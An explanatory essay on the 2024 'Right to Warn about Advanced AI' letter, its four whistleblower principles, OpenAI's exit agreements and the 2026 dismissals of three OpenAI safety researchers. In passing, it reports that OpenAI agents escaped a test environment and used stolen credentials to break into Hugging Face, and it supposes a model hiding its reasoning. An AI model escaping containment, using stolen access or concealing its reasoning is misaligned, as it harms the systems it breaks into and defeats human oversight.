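# The four principles of the "Right to Warn about Advanced AI" letter

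## What the letter asked for and why

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is an open letter that thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published on 4 June 2024. The signatories asked all companies building advanced AI to commit to four principles that would protect staff who warn about the technology's dangers.

Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Five who had left the company gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other six, four of whom still worked there, signed anonymously. Kokotajlo said they feared retaliation, meaning any penalty for raising a concern, such as dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or the loss of shares. Two signatories came from Google DeepMind, and both gave their names: Ramana Kumar, a former employee, and Neel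 Nanda, who still worked there. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

### The argument

The signatories' starting point was that AI companies know a good deal that outsiders don't about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. The harms they listed range from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over autonomous systems that could end in human extinction. Yet in the signatories' view, the companies had only weak duties in mid-2024 to tell governments about any of this, and no duty to tell civil society.

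The signatories also did not expect companies to volunteer the information, given their financial incentives to avoid oversight. They doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would change those incentives. They named no company, but the phrase fits OpenAI, where a nonprofit board governed a for-profit business. That board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days.

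The signatories reasoned that, without effective government oversight, current and former employees were among the few people able to hold a company to account. But these employees had signed confidentiality agreements that forbade them from revealing non-public information about the company, which was most of what they knew. An employee with a concern could raise it with the company and almost nobody else, even if the company was the problem.

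In a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Hilton gave the example of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a thorough set of safety commitments the company had published. If commercial pressure left the team responsible for it with too little time to do the work properly, the public would have no good way to find out, and the team would have nowhere outside the company to turn.

American law mostly limited protected disclosures, the reports for which it forbids retaliation, to reports of illegal conduct. Someone in finance who reports a violation has government protection and may collect a share of the fine, as TIME explained in an interview with Saunders and Kokotajlo. But a researcher who thought a company had rushed a model's safety tests would often have had no violation to report, because hardly any law dealt with advanced AI development. The signatories therefore built their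 principles around the "risk-related concern", a reasoned worry that an AI system is causing or could cause harm, whether or not anyone has broken a law.

Existing law did cover some complaints. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements violated federal whistleblower protections. But that complaint was about the contracts, and it gave no general protection to someone worried about a model. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) says the controversy over those contracts helped persuade lawmakers that new whistleblower legislation was needed.

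### OpenAI's exit agreements

The contracts had become news less than three weeks before the letter, when Kelsey Piper of Vox reported on 17 May 2024 that OpenAI was making departing employees choose between their vested equity and their freedom to criticise the company. Vested equity is company shares, or similar rights, that an employee has already earned. At a start-up it can be most of a person's pay, and employees generally regard it as already theirs, like last year's salary.

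Under OpenAI's exit papers (OpenAI, 2024), departing employees with vested units had 60 days to sign a general release or lose the units. Those who signed got only permission to keep them. In exchange, they accepted a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism of a company, even criticism that is true and based on public information. They also had to keep the terms of the deal secret "now and forever" from everyone but immediate family, a lawyer, an accountant and a tax adviser. If they broke either promise, OpenAI could take back the equity and recover its legal costs.

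Piper described this as a lifetime ban on criticism, in a passage that Futurism quoted. The non-disparagement clause indeed had no end date, but its scope was a little narrower than "criticism" suggests. It applied to disparaging or derogatory statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", and it left intact any rights that employees cannot legally sign away. Former staff could also still give information to a government investigation, though they could not safely tell a reporter the same thing.

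OpenAI pressed people to sign quickly. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, and when the employees asked for more time, company representatives reminded them that their equity was at stake. One former employee declined to sign and sought legal advice. OpenAI then changed its threat and said it would exclude him from future tender offers, the occasional share sales that the company arranges, unless he signed. Since OpenAI's shares did not trade on any exchange, that could leave him with equity he could not sell.

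Kokotajlo refused to sign. He had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024, having lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. In a LessWrong discussion that the user simeon_c started, he put what he stood to lose at about 85% of his family's net worth. He told Kevin Roose of The New York Times, in a report that the NZ Herald reprinted, that the equity was worth roughly $1.7 million. Later accounts round this up, to approximately $2 million in a TIME profile and "nearly $2 million" in the AI Whistleblower Initiative's case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

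Kokotajlo's refusal gave him only limited freedom to speak. He wrote that he wanted to keep the ability to criticise OpenAI, but he was still under the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining. He could say that he no longer trusted the company, but he could not freely describe what he had seen there.

OpenAI backed down within a week. On 18 May Altman apologised, wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, and said he had not known about the provision. Piper then published company documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. In April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company's equity-holding entity, which included the power to cancel former employees' equity or block its sale, though he may have signed without reading every clause. In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its competitor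 Anthropic, accused Altman in a court declaration of lying directly to employees about how much he had known (Fortune, 2025).

On 22 and 23 May, OpenAI announced that it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and would not cancel vested units, whether or not people had signed. Kokotajlo kept his equity. OpenAI also released former employees from their existing non-disparagement promises, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that clauses binding both sides stayed in force.

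Some former staff remained uneasy. Saunders pointed out that OpenAI had told people in his position by email that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than releasing them from it. A spokesperson told Vox only that the company did not "expect" its practice of letting former employees sell equity in tender offers to change. In June Saunders told TIME that he might still lose access to equity worth millions by giving an interview. The exit papers in the news were all OpenAI's, but the signatories addressed their demands to the whole industry.

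### The four principles

The signatories asked each company to commit to the following:

1. The company will not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticising it over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. The company will facilitate a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees can take risk-related concerns to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organization with relevant expertise.
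3. The company will support "a culture of open criticism" and let current and former employees raise risk-related concerns about its technologies with the public as well as with those three recipients, provided that trade secrets and other intellectual property have appropriate protection.
4. The company will not retaliate against current and former employees who make risk-related confidential information public "after other processes have failed".

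In the second principle, a process is verifiably anonymous if its users can check, without trusting the company, that it cannot reveal who they are. The independent organization is an expert body outside the company's control, whose role is to judge concerns that no regulator has the remit or the skill to assess.

In the fourth principle, the signatories accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should try an adequate anonymous process first once one exists. Until then, employees "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public". The fourth principle therefore depends on the second, and a company that never creates the process cannot object that an employee failed to use it. The signatories did not define "adequate" or say when a process counts as having failed.

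In his commentary *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders wrote that the four items are "principles, not laws". In his view, they show the direction company policy and legislation should take, and anyone putting them into practice would have to work out the details. He still expected employees and the public to be able to tell whether a company was broadly following them.

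His most useful addition is to match each principle to a kind of information. The first covers public information about the company and personal opinions that reveal nothing confidential. The second lets an employee share confidential information related to a concern, but only inside the reporting channel. The third lets the employee discuss such information openly, except for intellectual property and trade secrets. The fourth, a last resort, covers all confidential information relevant to the concern, though the employee is still expected to reveal as little as possible.

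The third principle makes sense only if trade secrets are a small part of what companies keep confidential. Saunders counts knowledge as a trade secret if another organization could use it to copy a system and weaken the company's competitive advantage. Confidential information also includes internal discussions and facts about safety measures that give no such advantage. He imagines a company whose staff openly tell each other that they don't care whether its AI makes fair decisions. An employee who repeated this outside the company would reveal nothing about how the technology works but would still breach a typical confidentiality agreement.

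Saunders also describes limits to the protection. An employee who uses a monthly invitation to post about safety work to attack her manager is misusing the third principle. Someone who submits unrelated intellectual property through a whistleblower form, hoping it will leak, is misusing the second. Saunders quotes the first principle without the published letter's limit to risk-related concerns, so his version would protect criticism of any kind.

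### OpenAI's response and the complaint about specifics

OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held responded the same day, saying the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reported that the company also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" for staff and a new Safety and Security Committee of board members and company safety leaders. Held's statement did not commit OpenAI to any of the four principles. Google declined to comment.

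Some outside readers were disappointed that the signatories warned of catastrophe but described almost nothing that had actually gone wrong. In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Casey Newton found only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times report. Kokotajlo had said that Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, that some OpenAI staff believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4, and that a joint safety board had not approved the test. Microsoft disputed this at the time. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, was harsher, writing in *The Open Letter* that the signatories were worrying about "a piece of paper they signed" when they could have been naming the dangers, whatever the consequences for themselves.

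Newton himself replied that the signatories' agreements forbade them to say more. In remarks that Mowshowitz collected, Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who went on to the AI evaluator METR, put confidentiality agreements first among the things that hold back criticism of AI companies. She noted that a non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information, because anything a person learned on the inside is already off limits. On that view, OpenAI's retreat on non-disparagement in May removed the smaller obstacle to criticism.

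Some evidence supports this reply. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods OpenAI's security had holes through which he or hundreds of other engineers could have stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. The June letter contained nothing this specific, so at least one signatory, Saunders, evidently knew more than he said in it.

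Nanda signed even though he said he had nothing he wanted to warn about at Google DeepMind or at Anthropic, where he had worked before. He thought any company trying to build AI that could threaten humanity had to earn public trust, and that giving its employees a protected right to speak up was a first step.

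## Letting employees criticise openly: the first and third principles

To honour the first principle, a company mostly has to change its paperwork. The principle covers "any agreement", so the company would have to remove bans on risk-related criticism from offer letters, employment contracts, exit papers and settlements. Settlements would probably be the hardest to change, because a company that pays a departing employee to drop a legal claim usually wants silence in return, and the employee may be glad to accept those terms. When OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement clauses in 2024, it kept the clauses that bound both sides. Read strictly, the first principle would cover those too.

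People who signed non-disparagement agreements before the company changed its policy need a written release, and they need to know that their equity is safe. The first principle's phrase "hindering any vested economic benefit" is broad enough to cover excluding them from share sales as well as cancelling their equity.

The published text lets companies keep some limits on criticism, such as a clause against insulting a former manager, because a manager's temper has nothing to do with AI risk. But an employee who relies on an exception for risk has to guess, before she speaks, whether a court would agree that her complaint qualifies. Deleting the non-disparagement clause altogether is simpler and easier for outsiders to check, because former employees can publish a blank copy of the contract, unless the company has made the terms themselves secret, as OpenAI had.

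### Why a clause matters even if nobody enforces it

The signatories asked companies neither to "enter into" nor to "enforce" such agreements, and these are separate promises. A company that promises only not to enforce a clause keeps the legal right to do so. It can change its mind under new management or when a critic says something damaging, and the employee carries that risk for as long as the clause lasts. Even a clause that a court would throw out can keep people quiet, because they would have to pay lawyers to challenge it. A company that promises only to leave the clause out of new contracts does nothing for the people it has already hired.

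On 3 November 2026, The Washington Post reported that some of Google DeepMind's British staff were protesting against a non-disparagement clause in their contracts. The newspaper had seen a contract in which the ban continued indefinitely after the employee left, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish summary of the report. Two researchers had resigned in October over Google's military work, which prompted UK colleagues to check their own contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

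Dozens of employees discussed the clause on an internal platform, some of them posting emoji that alluded to George Orwell's *1984*. Staff also began petitioning management to remove the clause, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Google replied that it does not enforce such restrictions against former employees. It said that when it last revised its terms, it stopped including the post-employment ban in new contracts, but it did not change the old ones.

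Google has therefore kept only part of each promise. According to Spider's Web, new hires can criticise the company once they leave, but they still accept a ban for as long as they work there. Earlier hires have only an assurance. One employee said, in a remark also quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, that "if it's not enforceable", the reason for the clause "is to basically intimidate people". Inertia is a less sinister explanation, since large employers don't often reopen old contracts. But Google would lose very little by releasing earlier hires in writing, because it says it doesn't use the right it would be giving up.

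Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned from Google DeepMind on 20 October, criticised the company publicly before she had any assurance that it would not sue her. She objected to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to Israel. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she had always been prepared to lose her job over her activism, but "being sued by Google is different". In the first week of November, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. Liguori had joined in May 2023, so Google was probably already using the clause when two of the lab's current and former staff signed the Right to Warn letter a year later.

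Liguori's case shows that the clause did not silence everyone, but there is no way to count how many people it did, though the two current employees who spoke to the Post insisted on anonymity.

American securities regulators have treated wording alone as an offence in one narrow area. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule forbids companies to impede anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The contractor KBR made witnesses in internal investigations sign a warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. In 2015 the SEC fined KBR $130,000 for this, although it knew of nobody whom the warning had stopped.

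Whistleblowers made a similar argument in a July 2024 complaint to the SEC about OpenAI. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive any right to a whistleblower's reward. They asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement and to make it tell past and current employees that they were free to report violations. No public penalty seems to have followed. Even a complete victory would have protected only reports to the government, whereas the first principle is about public criticism.

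### Where the third principle draws the line

The first principle stops a company from punishing critics through their vested equity, but it does not mention firing them. Saunders imagines a company, AICorp, that fires an employee for writing a paper that criticises the AI industry in general and uses only public information. He treats this as a breach of the third principle, which requires companies to support a culture of open criticism.

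The third principle also covers confidential information. Employees may discuss it publicly if it relates to a risk and if trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected.

Some safety findings are confidential but clearly no help to a competitor, such as the fact that a team had one week for tests that needed a month. Other findings combine a safety concern with details that competitors could use. Suppose a researcher discovers that a model began hiding its reasoning after a particular change to its training. The public has an interest in knowing about the hiding, but she can hardly let anyone check her claim without describing the change, which may be what competitors want to know. If she leaves that detail out, the company can dismiss her warning as vague.

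A finding can also be dangerous to publish without being a trade secret. The security holes at OpenAI that Saunders described to the Senate would have been useful to thieves while they were open, but they gave OpenAI no advantage over anyone. The third principle makes no exception for such information. However, its phrase "other intellectual property interests" could protect too much. A company normally owns the copyright in its employees' memos, so an aggressive lawyer might argue that staff cannot quote a memo at any length, whatever it contains.

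Written guidance could settle many of these cases in advance. A company might tell staff they may discuss testing schedules, the size of safety teams and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, but not training methods or unfixed security holes. It could add worked examples of borderline cases. If the guidance was unclear, an employee could submit a draft for clearance before publishing.

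But pre-clearance can easily become a veto. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. He also said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. A fair process would let reviewers remove only trade secrets, and would require them to answer by a fixed date with written reasons. An employee would then know that the company could not fire her for publishing text it had cleared.

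Saunders wants companies to encourage open criticism as well as not punish it. In his good example, AICorp encourages employees once a month to post about how its safety work is going, "warts and all", and lets them share technical work in progress so that outside researchers can comment. In his bad example, the company issues the same invitation but quietly reprimands anyone who posts something negative, so only praise appears. Outsiders would not see the reprimands, but they could notice that months of posts about difficult work contained no bad news.

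Liguori told Breese that a senior manager at Google DeepMind refused her request to discuss Project Nimbus in a team meeting. She also said that when she shared news articles about the project in internal channels, posts containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaking a policy against "aggressive language". Google says it encourages open discussion of safety and responsibility and gives staff internal channels for raising problems. Her account is weak evidence of a breach, because an employer can reasonably moderate its own chat system and the third principle mainly concerns what staff may tell outsiders. But an employee who cannot raise a subject in a team meeting is unlikely to expect the company to welcome her views on it in a newspaper.

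### The dismissals at OpenAI

The most serious dispute so far under the third principle began around 1 October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. In July OpenAI had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then let two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the attack. Korbak was the technical contact for their investigation, and Balesni also helped investigate the attack.

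OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that the three had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). In a public statement on 9 October, the company wrote that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required "a high degree of trust". It told NPR that each of the three had broken its rules more than once and that their mishandling of information went beyond dealings with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also gave NPR a memo to staff in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

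Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, and he denied ever sharing any. He had also worked on a joint effort between companies to keep AI systems easy to monitor. In their letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three researchers maintained that he had removed sensitive details from material before he shared it. Balesni said the reasons given for the dismissals were pretexts and invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns in writing.

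Korbak wrote that he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Nobody specified what he had said or when, or gave him anything in writing. In a post that ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also covered, he said that talking to METR was his job.

Wang's case, by contrast, concerned access to information rather than disclosure. She wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She had once needed the inbox for work and afterwards could not get the IT department to remove her access. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch and two co-authors (2026), adds that, by her account, she opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes. Wang had also coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up.

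The two sides agree on a good deal. Wang accepts that she had access she no longer needed. OpenAI implied in its statement to NPR that contact with an outside evaluator was at least part of its complaint. The company also endorsed the recommendations in the researchers' letter, which urged it to keep working with outside evaluators and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules, and whether that was the real reason OpenAI dismissed them.

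OpenAI could be right that Balesni and Korbak broke its rules and still have violated the third principle. METR looks very much like the "independent organization with relevant expertise" that the signatories had in mind. If either of them gave it risk-related findings that contained no trade secrets, the third principle protected them, even if company policy forbade it. If the findings did contain trade secrets, they could have lost that protection despite acting in good faith. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. That could well be a trade secret, but it could also be exactly what an investigator needs to work out how a swarm of agents got out.

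For Balesni and Korbak, the best evidence would be the messages, along with the policies in force when they sent them and any written instructions about what METR could see. METR would know what it received, but it declined to comment to NPR. For Wang, the email system's logs and her requests to the IT department would show how often she used the inbox and whether she had tried to give up her access. It would also help to know when OpenAI opened its investigation and how it had treated other employees who made similar mistakes. If colleagues outside the safety teams had kept their jobs after similar breaches, the researchers' claim of a pretext would be much stronger. An independent reviewer could examine all this without publishing anything confidential.

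Outside observers disagreed about the dismissals before they had such evidence. Congressman Greg Casar wrote that the company appeared to be "firing whistleblowers". Charlie Bullock of LawAI withheld judgement because he did not know what the researchers had shared or with whom. But he doubted that the law should protect disclosures to private safety organizations at all, which would put him at odds with the third principle if a legislature adopted it.

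The dismissals may have harmed the culture at OpenAI even if they were justified. The researchers warned that the company's communications about their departure had made colleagues more afraid to disagree openly. Wang said the lesson for remaining staff was "you could be next, without being told why". OpenAI may have had good reasons to keep the details private, including the researchers' privacy. But staff who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell how to avoid it, so their safest response is to talk to outsiders less.

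### Criticism that companies tolerated

Many AI company employees openly criticised the industry in 2026. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems, which it called "pacing", Wang's term. Two years earlier, the Right to Warn letter had thirteen signatories, six of them anonymous. But the July letter was much less risky to sign, because a company cannot easily punish hundreds of people at once, and the signatories were asking the whole industry to change and did not have to reveal anything about their own employers. Some executives of top AI companies later called for a slowdown too.

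Google employees took a larger personal risk in the spring. Over 600 of them petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject a contract giving the Pentagon access to Google's AI. After Google signed it anyway, several criticised the deal publicly. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote on X that he had "spent the last 2 months trying to prevent this" (Fortune, 2026). Turner was criticising a specific decision by his employer under his own name, which is much closer to what the third principle protects. He later co-wrote Koch's article against OpenAI.

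Jacob Coxon reached the largest audience. After three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, he announced on X on 8 September that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Coxon was leaving, so he no longer had a job to lose, and his most widely quoted lines were opinions about the companies' priorities. The first principle alone would protect a departing employee who voiced such opinions, because he would not need to reveal confidential information.

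## Building an anonymous reporting channel: the second principle

The second principle requires an anonymous reporting channel that former employees can use, whose anonymity users can verify for themselves, and that leads to regulators and an independent organization as well as the board. This goes further than the anonymous hotlines many large companies already run.

The letter does not include a deadline, but without one nobody can say when the process has failed and the fourth principle applies. In an example from Saunders, a company gives itself 30 days to tell an employee how it will address her concern. Investigators also need a way to question the reporter without learning who she is, because a first report is rarely complete.

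Whether former employees can use a channel is a useful test of how open it is. They may be more willing to report than current employees, since a company cannot fire someone who has already left. But they no longer have company logins, so they cannot use a form that works only on the internal network.

### What "verifiably" adds to "anonymous"

An employee who fills in a web form on her work laptop leaves traces, such as her network address and the time she sent it. Her employer can promise not to look at them, but she has to take the promise on trust. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises people who report anonymously through the company's Integrity Line that "we have no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". That may well be true, but an employee cannot confirm it from the policy.

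A form that works from a personal device on a home connection would keep the report out of her employer's logs. Outside experts can inspect the software if its code is public, and a security firm can audit the running system and publish its findings. Neither check is complete, because a company might not be running the code it published and could change the system after an audit, but they would still give her much better grounds for confidence than a sentence in a policy.

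### Who runs the channel and who receives the reports

A company-run inbox is cheap, and the people who read it understand the company's technology. But the company holds all the logs, so the inbox keeps a reporter anonymous only to colleagues who can't access those logs.

With an outside hotline, a contractor keeps the logs and passes only the text of each report to the company. This helps prevent a curious manager or IT department from identifying the reporter. However, the company pays the contractor and writes the contract, and a court could order the contractor to hand over its records.

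An encrypted drop box offers the strongest protection. Many newsrooms use one called SecureDrop, which sources reach through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Each source gets a random code name and uses it to check for replies, so even the operator never learns her address. But many people are unfamiliar with Tor, and the operator can't easily tell whether a sender has ever worked for the company.

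The choice of recipients matters as much as the software. In Saunders's bad example, a whistleblower phone line leads to a single board member, who can identify the caller and keep embarrassing concerns quiet. In his good example, the report goes simultaneously to every board member, to an employee of a regulator if the concern falls within the regulator's remit, and to a technically trained employee of a government body that has expertise but no regulatory power.

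Companies would probably prefer stepwise delivery, in which a report is sent outside only if the company fails to deal with it. This keeps confidential information among fewer people and spares regulators many minor complaints, but it also gives the first recipient time to suppress the report or prepare a defence. Simultaneous delivery makes suppression pointless because someone outside the company already has a copy.

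### How a report's content can identify its author

Even perfect software cannot hide clues in the report itself about who wrote it. Suppose a researcher reports that her company ignored a worrying result in a safety test. Only 12 people saw the result, and 3 of them objected in a meeting. If management assumes that one of the objectors wrote the report, it has only 3 suspects. If she was actually one of the 9 who kept quiet, management will wrongly suspect the 3 who objected.

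She could leave out the test and write only that the model has shown signs of dangerous behaviour, which perhaps 60 people know. Any of them could then be the author, although management would still suspect the 3 objectors first. The board would have less to act on, because it would not know which result to ask for.

Delay could help more. If she waits a month, the company may have circulated the result to 200 people, and another 20 may have objected to it. The original 3 would no longer stand out, but by then the company might have released the model.

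An independent organization offers a way around this. She could send it the full report and send the board a vaguer one. The organization could then ask the company for every test result from that quarter, without revealing which result prompted the request.

Follow-up questions carry the same risk, because some answers could come only from someone who was in the room, so the reporter needs to be free to refuse. OpenAI's policy rightly lets the reporter decide whether to agree when investigators ask for more information or a meeting through the Integrity Line.

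### The published policies at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. According to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), the policy was three pages long. It offered an anonymous channel with two-way communication, but it put the legal team in control and let the company decide whether people who reported concerns heard back.

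The 13-page revision of 12 January 2026 is better. OpenAI moved the channel to its Compliance team and recognised "AI Safety Concerns" as a separate category, which covers any good-faith worry that its technology could cause harm. This category is very close to the letter's "risk-related concern". AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations.

OpenAI also introduced deadlines, but only for misconduct reports. It aims to acknowledge these within two business days and, barring exceptional circumstances, gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, it promises only to tell an anonymous reporter when the review has ended. An intentional breach of OpenAI's safety policies counts as misconduct, so the deadlines apply to a report of one, but not to an employee's concern that a model is dangerous when nobody has broken a rule. The signatories most wanted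 to protect employees with this kind of concern.

A safety concern does not automatically reach the board. Compliance staff review it with experts and may decide that the right people have already considered it. They can also pass it to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate". OpenAI staff may approach government authorities without telling the company, but they have to do so themselves. The policy names no private organization that may receive concerns. It lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct, and contact with outside safety organizations was at issue in two of the October 2026 dismissals.

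Former employees also have little protection, because the policy's general definition of personnel excludes them and OpenAI covers them only where European law requires it.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a narrower policy that covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more powerful models. Other kinds of misconduct fall under policies that Anthropic had not published, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Staff report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside provider, and can open the form without a company login.

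At Anthropic, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan at the time, or to the company's president if they concern Kaplan. An executive therefore reads the report first, whereas at OpenAI the Compliance team does. Neither company sends reports directly to a regulator or an independent organization. Anthropic promised internal and external reviews of compliance with the policy. If it let an outside reviewer test the reporting system and publish the results, it would come closer than OpenAI to making anonymity verifiable.

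### The Future of Life Institute's survey and scores

*Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, compared eight companies in November 2025, before Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI revised its own. The scores below run from 0 to 10. The three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, averaged 0.5 or less.

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
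|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers former staff, contractors and others | 10 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Anonymous two-way reporting | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Acknowledgement within seven days | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback within three months | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Right to appeal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regular outside audit and certification | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall average | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

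Four of these five companies got full marks for anonymity, but none got any marks for an independent audit, so employees had little means of verifying the anonymous channels. The companies also did far better at accepting reports than at answering them.

Some of the scores seem inconsistent with the companies' own answers. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it acknowledges reports within 7 days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. It also said that staff may go to regulators or other outside parties if it misses a deadline. As described, that would be the best commitment in the industry, yet Google scored 0 for acknowledgement and 2 for feedback. Outsiders cannot resolve the discrepancy without seeing the internal policies.

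OpenAI told the institute that it had no specific deadlines, which was true until the January revision. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said that it allows anonymous reports but that its policy specifies no technical measures to protect the reporter.

### Which policies are public

Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing policy was public, and cited Google's code of conduct. The institute did not accept this, because a code that lists reporting channels and forbids retaliation is not a full whistleblowing policy. The institute could not find the "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy" mentioned in Meta's code, although Meta's hotline is open to the public. xAI has said only that staff have protections when they tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

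AIWI has campaigned since July 2025 for companies to publish these documents. *AI Companies*, the open call for AIWI's "Publish Your Policies" campaign, sets out three levels of transparency. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than that a policy exists. At Level 1, it publishes the policy, including who may report, who investigates and how long they have. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and how many reporters later left the company.

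The campaign's table still puts Anthropic at Level 0, but AIWI moved it up in an article of 18 December 2025, after the partial policy appeared. By late January 2026, OpenAI had published a full policy and Anthropic a partial one. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral had published neither, and do not seem to have done so since. No company has reached Level 2, although AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54% of some 70 Dutch companies published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

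Publication also helps to protect anonymity, because an employee can read a public policy without anyone noticing. A former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically learn if he or she took training on the internal reporting process. Another employee told AIWI that it felt "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. At least one AI company disliked the campaign enough to send AIWI a cease-and-desist letter, as its founder Karl Koch said in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

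### The objection to channels run by company lawyers

A company's lawyers have a duty to protect the company. If they also run its reporting channel, the lawyers who receive an employee's complaint may later defend the company against her. Transformer raised this objection to OpenAI's 2024 policy, and the National Whistleblower Center advises insiders generally to avoid internal channels, especially those run by legal departments. Lawyers might also claim that their discussions of a report are privileged, which could keep evidence from an employee who sues over retaliation.

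OpenAI's move to Compliance partly addresses this objection. But AIWI could not tell how independent the Compliance team is from the legal department and senior executives, and OpenAI has not ruled out claiming privilege. Lawyers need some role, since they can recognise when a report triggers a legal duty. They could advise on a report after a copy has gone to someone outside the company.

AIWI also cites research showing that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Their share would be large in any case, because most whistleblowers start inside the company. Three-quarters of those who received awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021 had done so. A company also finds it hard to punish someone it cannot identify, so the figure supports real anonymity as much as it supports avoiding internal channels.

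### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. According to the official summary on CalMatters, it requires large AI developers to give covered employees an internal process for reporting anonymously. The employee must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act.

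The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and its response. It must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though not with an officer or director accused in the report. AIWI pointed out that OpenAI's policy does not mention either duty, but the company may still be carrying them out.

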